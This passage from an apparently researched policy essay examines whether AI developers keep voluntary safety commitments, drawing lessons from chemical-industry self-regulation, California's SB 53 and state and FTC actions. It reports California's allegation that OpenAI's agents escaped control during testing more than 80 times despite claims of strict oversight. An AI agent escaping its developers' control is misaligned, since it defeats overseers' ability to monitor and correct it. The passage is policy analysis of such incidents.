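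There are several objections to the study. Even without formal penalties, companies can shame laggards at private meetings, change one another's ideas of normal conduct and share methods that work. King and Lenox set out these arguments before testing them. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways that the comparison couldn't fully account for. And if public pressure improved the whole industry, members might do no better than others even though the pressure worked. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

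By 2002 the industry had also replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have impartial checks and some outside threat, from campaigners or government. He adds that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Self-regulation can therefore improve, though here it took outside criticism and the industry gave up some control over the checking.

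The American nuclear power industry had stronger backing from the start. King and Lenox report that its association twice gave the federal regulator its own assessments of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. No AI industry body is known to have done anything similar.

### Vague wording, amendments and competitors

Vague wording explains disputes over promises better than it explains breaches. Nobody can show that a company failed to keep its model weights in an "appropriately secure environment", so such cases are classed as unknown. The largest group of clear breaches involves the Seoul deadline, which was unusually precise.

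A developer can't withdraw a promise without the right to amend it, but that right can't be the whole cause. Every framework in METR's comparison allows updates, so developers could also have tightened their rules or left them alone. Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed something. Companies have a motive to weaken promises that are costly to keep, and amending the framework is a respectable way to do it.

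Competitors' behaviour is harder to separate from cost because it largely determines the cost, as a pause is much more expensive if rivals keep going. Gallagher describes an argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded for safety comes under pressure to maximise profit. Text watermarks fit the competition explanation well, since OpenAI began using one only after European law required every provider to mark text.

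The same reasoning may help explain why OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during development. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring after the Hugging Face hack. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" against smaller competitors but might also be necessary. Both could be true, since a rule that costs OpenAI little extra might still make the industry safer.

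Competition can't explain everything, however. Anthropic kept its military limits while OpenAI was making its own deal with the Pentagon.

### Has the law made a difference?

If legal force matters, developers should have published reports on time more often once SB 53 required one with each new frontier model. In the count, they published three of eight reports on time and in full in 2025, and five of seven in 2026. The increase is consistent with an effect of the law, but the mix of developers also changed. All the 2026 launches came from OpenAI and Google, while the 2025 group included xAI and Meta. OpenAI also published GPT-5's report on launch day, months before the law took effect.

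California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 in its first eleven months, despite the Midas Project's complaints about GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers. The maximum fine is only $1 million. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour. A fine that small can't by itself make it worth keeping a promise that delays a model by weeks, though bad publicity from a court case might.

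SB 53 also leaves companies free to choose promises that are easy to keep. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework it wrote for the law, because the framework sets out levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher quotes, considers the law's flexibility a strength, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards. He may be right about the technical details, but a high compliance rate is still less informative when companies can choose what they promise.

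Officials have relied more on older laws against misleading the public. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while ignoring warnings about self-harm and violence (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Four of the counts are for deceptive and unfair trade practices (Quartz, 2026). The state later asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The case is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, not the frontier commitments.

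California's suit against OpenAI is more relevant. The state served a subpoena on the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state seeks civil penalties and an injunction. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation, but the company says it has engaged constructively (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

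The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

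*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the FTC could use safety statements. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A word like "isolated" or "monitored" might therefore be harmless in one document but a testable claim in a sales pitch. The FTC could also allege unfairness, but it would have to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid.

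These laws can give a voluntary promise some legal force, whether or not it appears in a framework covered by SB 53. But so far the states have sued over harm they say has already happened. No authority is known to have acted over a late safety report or a missing risk tier. A developer that quietly breaks a promise without causing an accident still faces little legal risk.

Such enforcement may also lead companies to promise less. King and Lenox noted that a chemical company could cite its membership of Responsible Care as a defence after an accident. For an AI developer in 2026, a detailed promise might instead become evidence against it, so its lawyers may prefer vaguer wording. They may also worry about giving outside evaluators access, since Brinsa reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR. The EU's rule on marking AI content avoids this problem because it applies even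 to companies that promise nothing.
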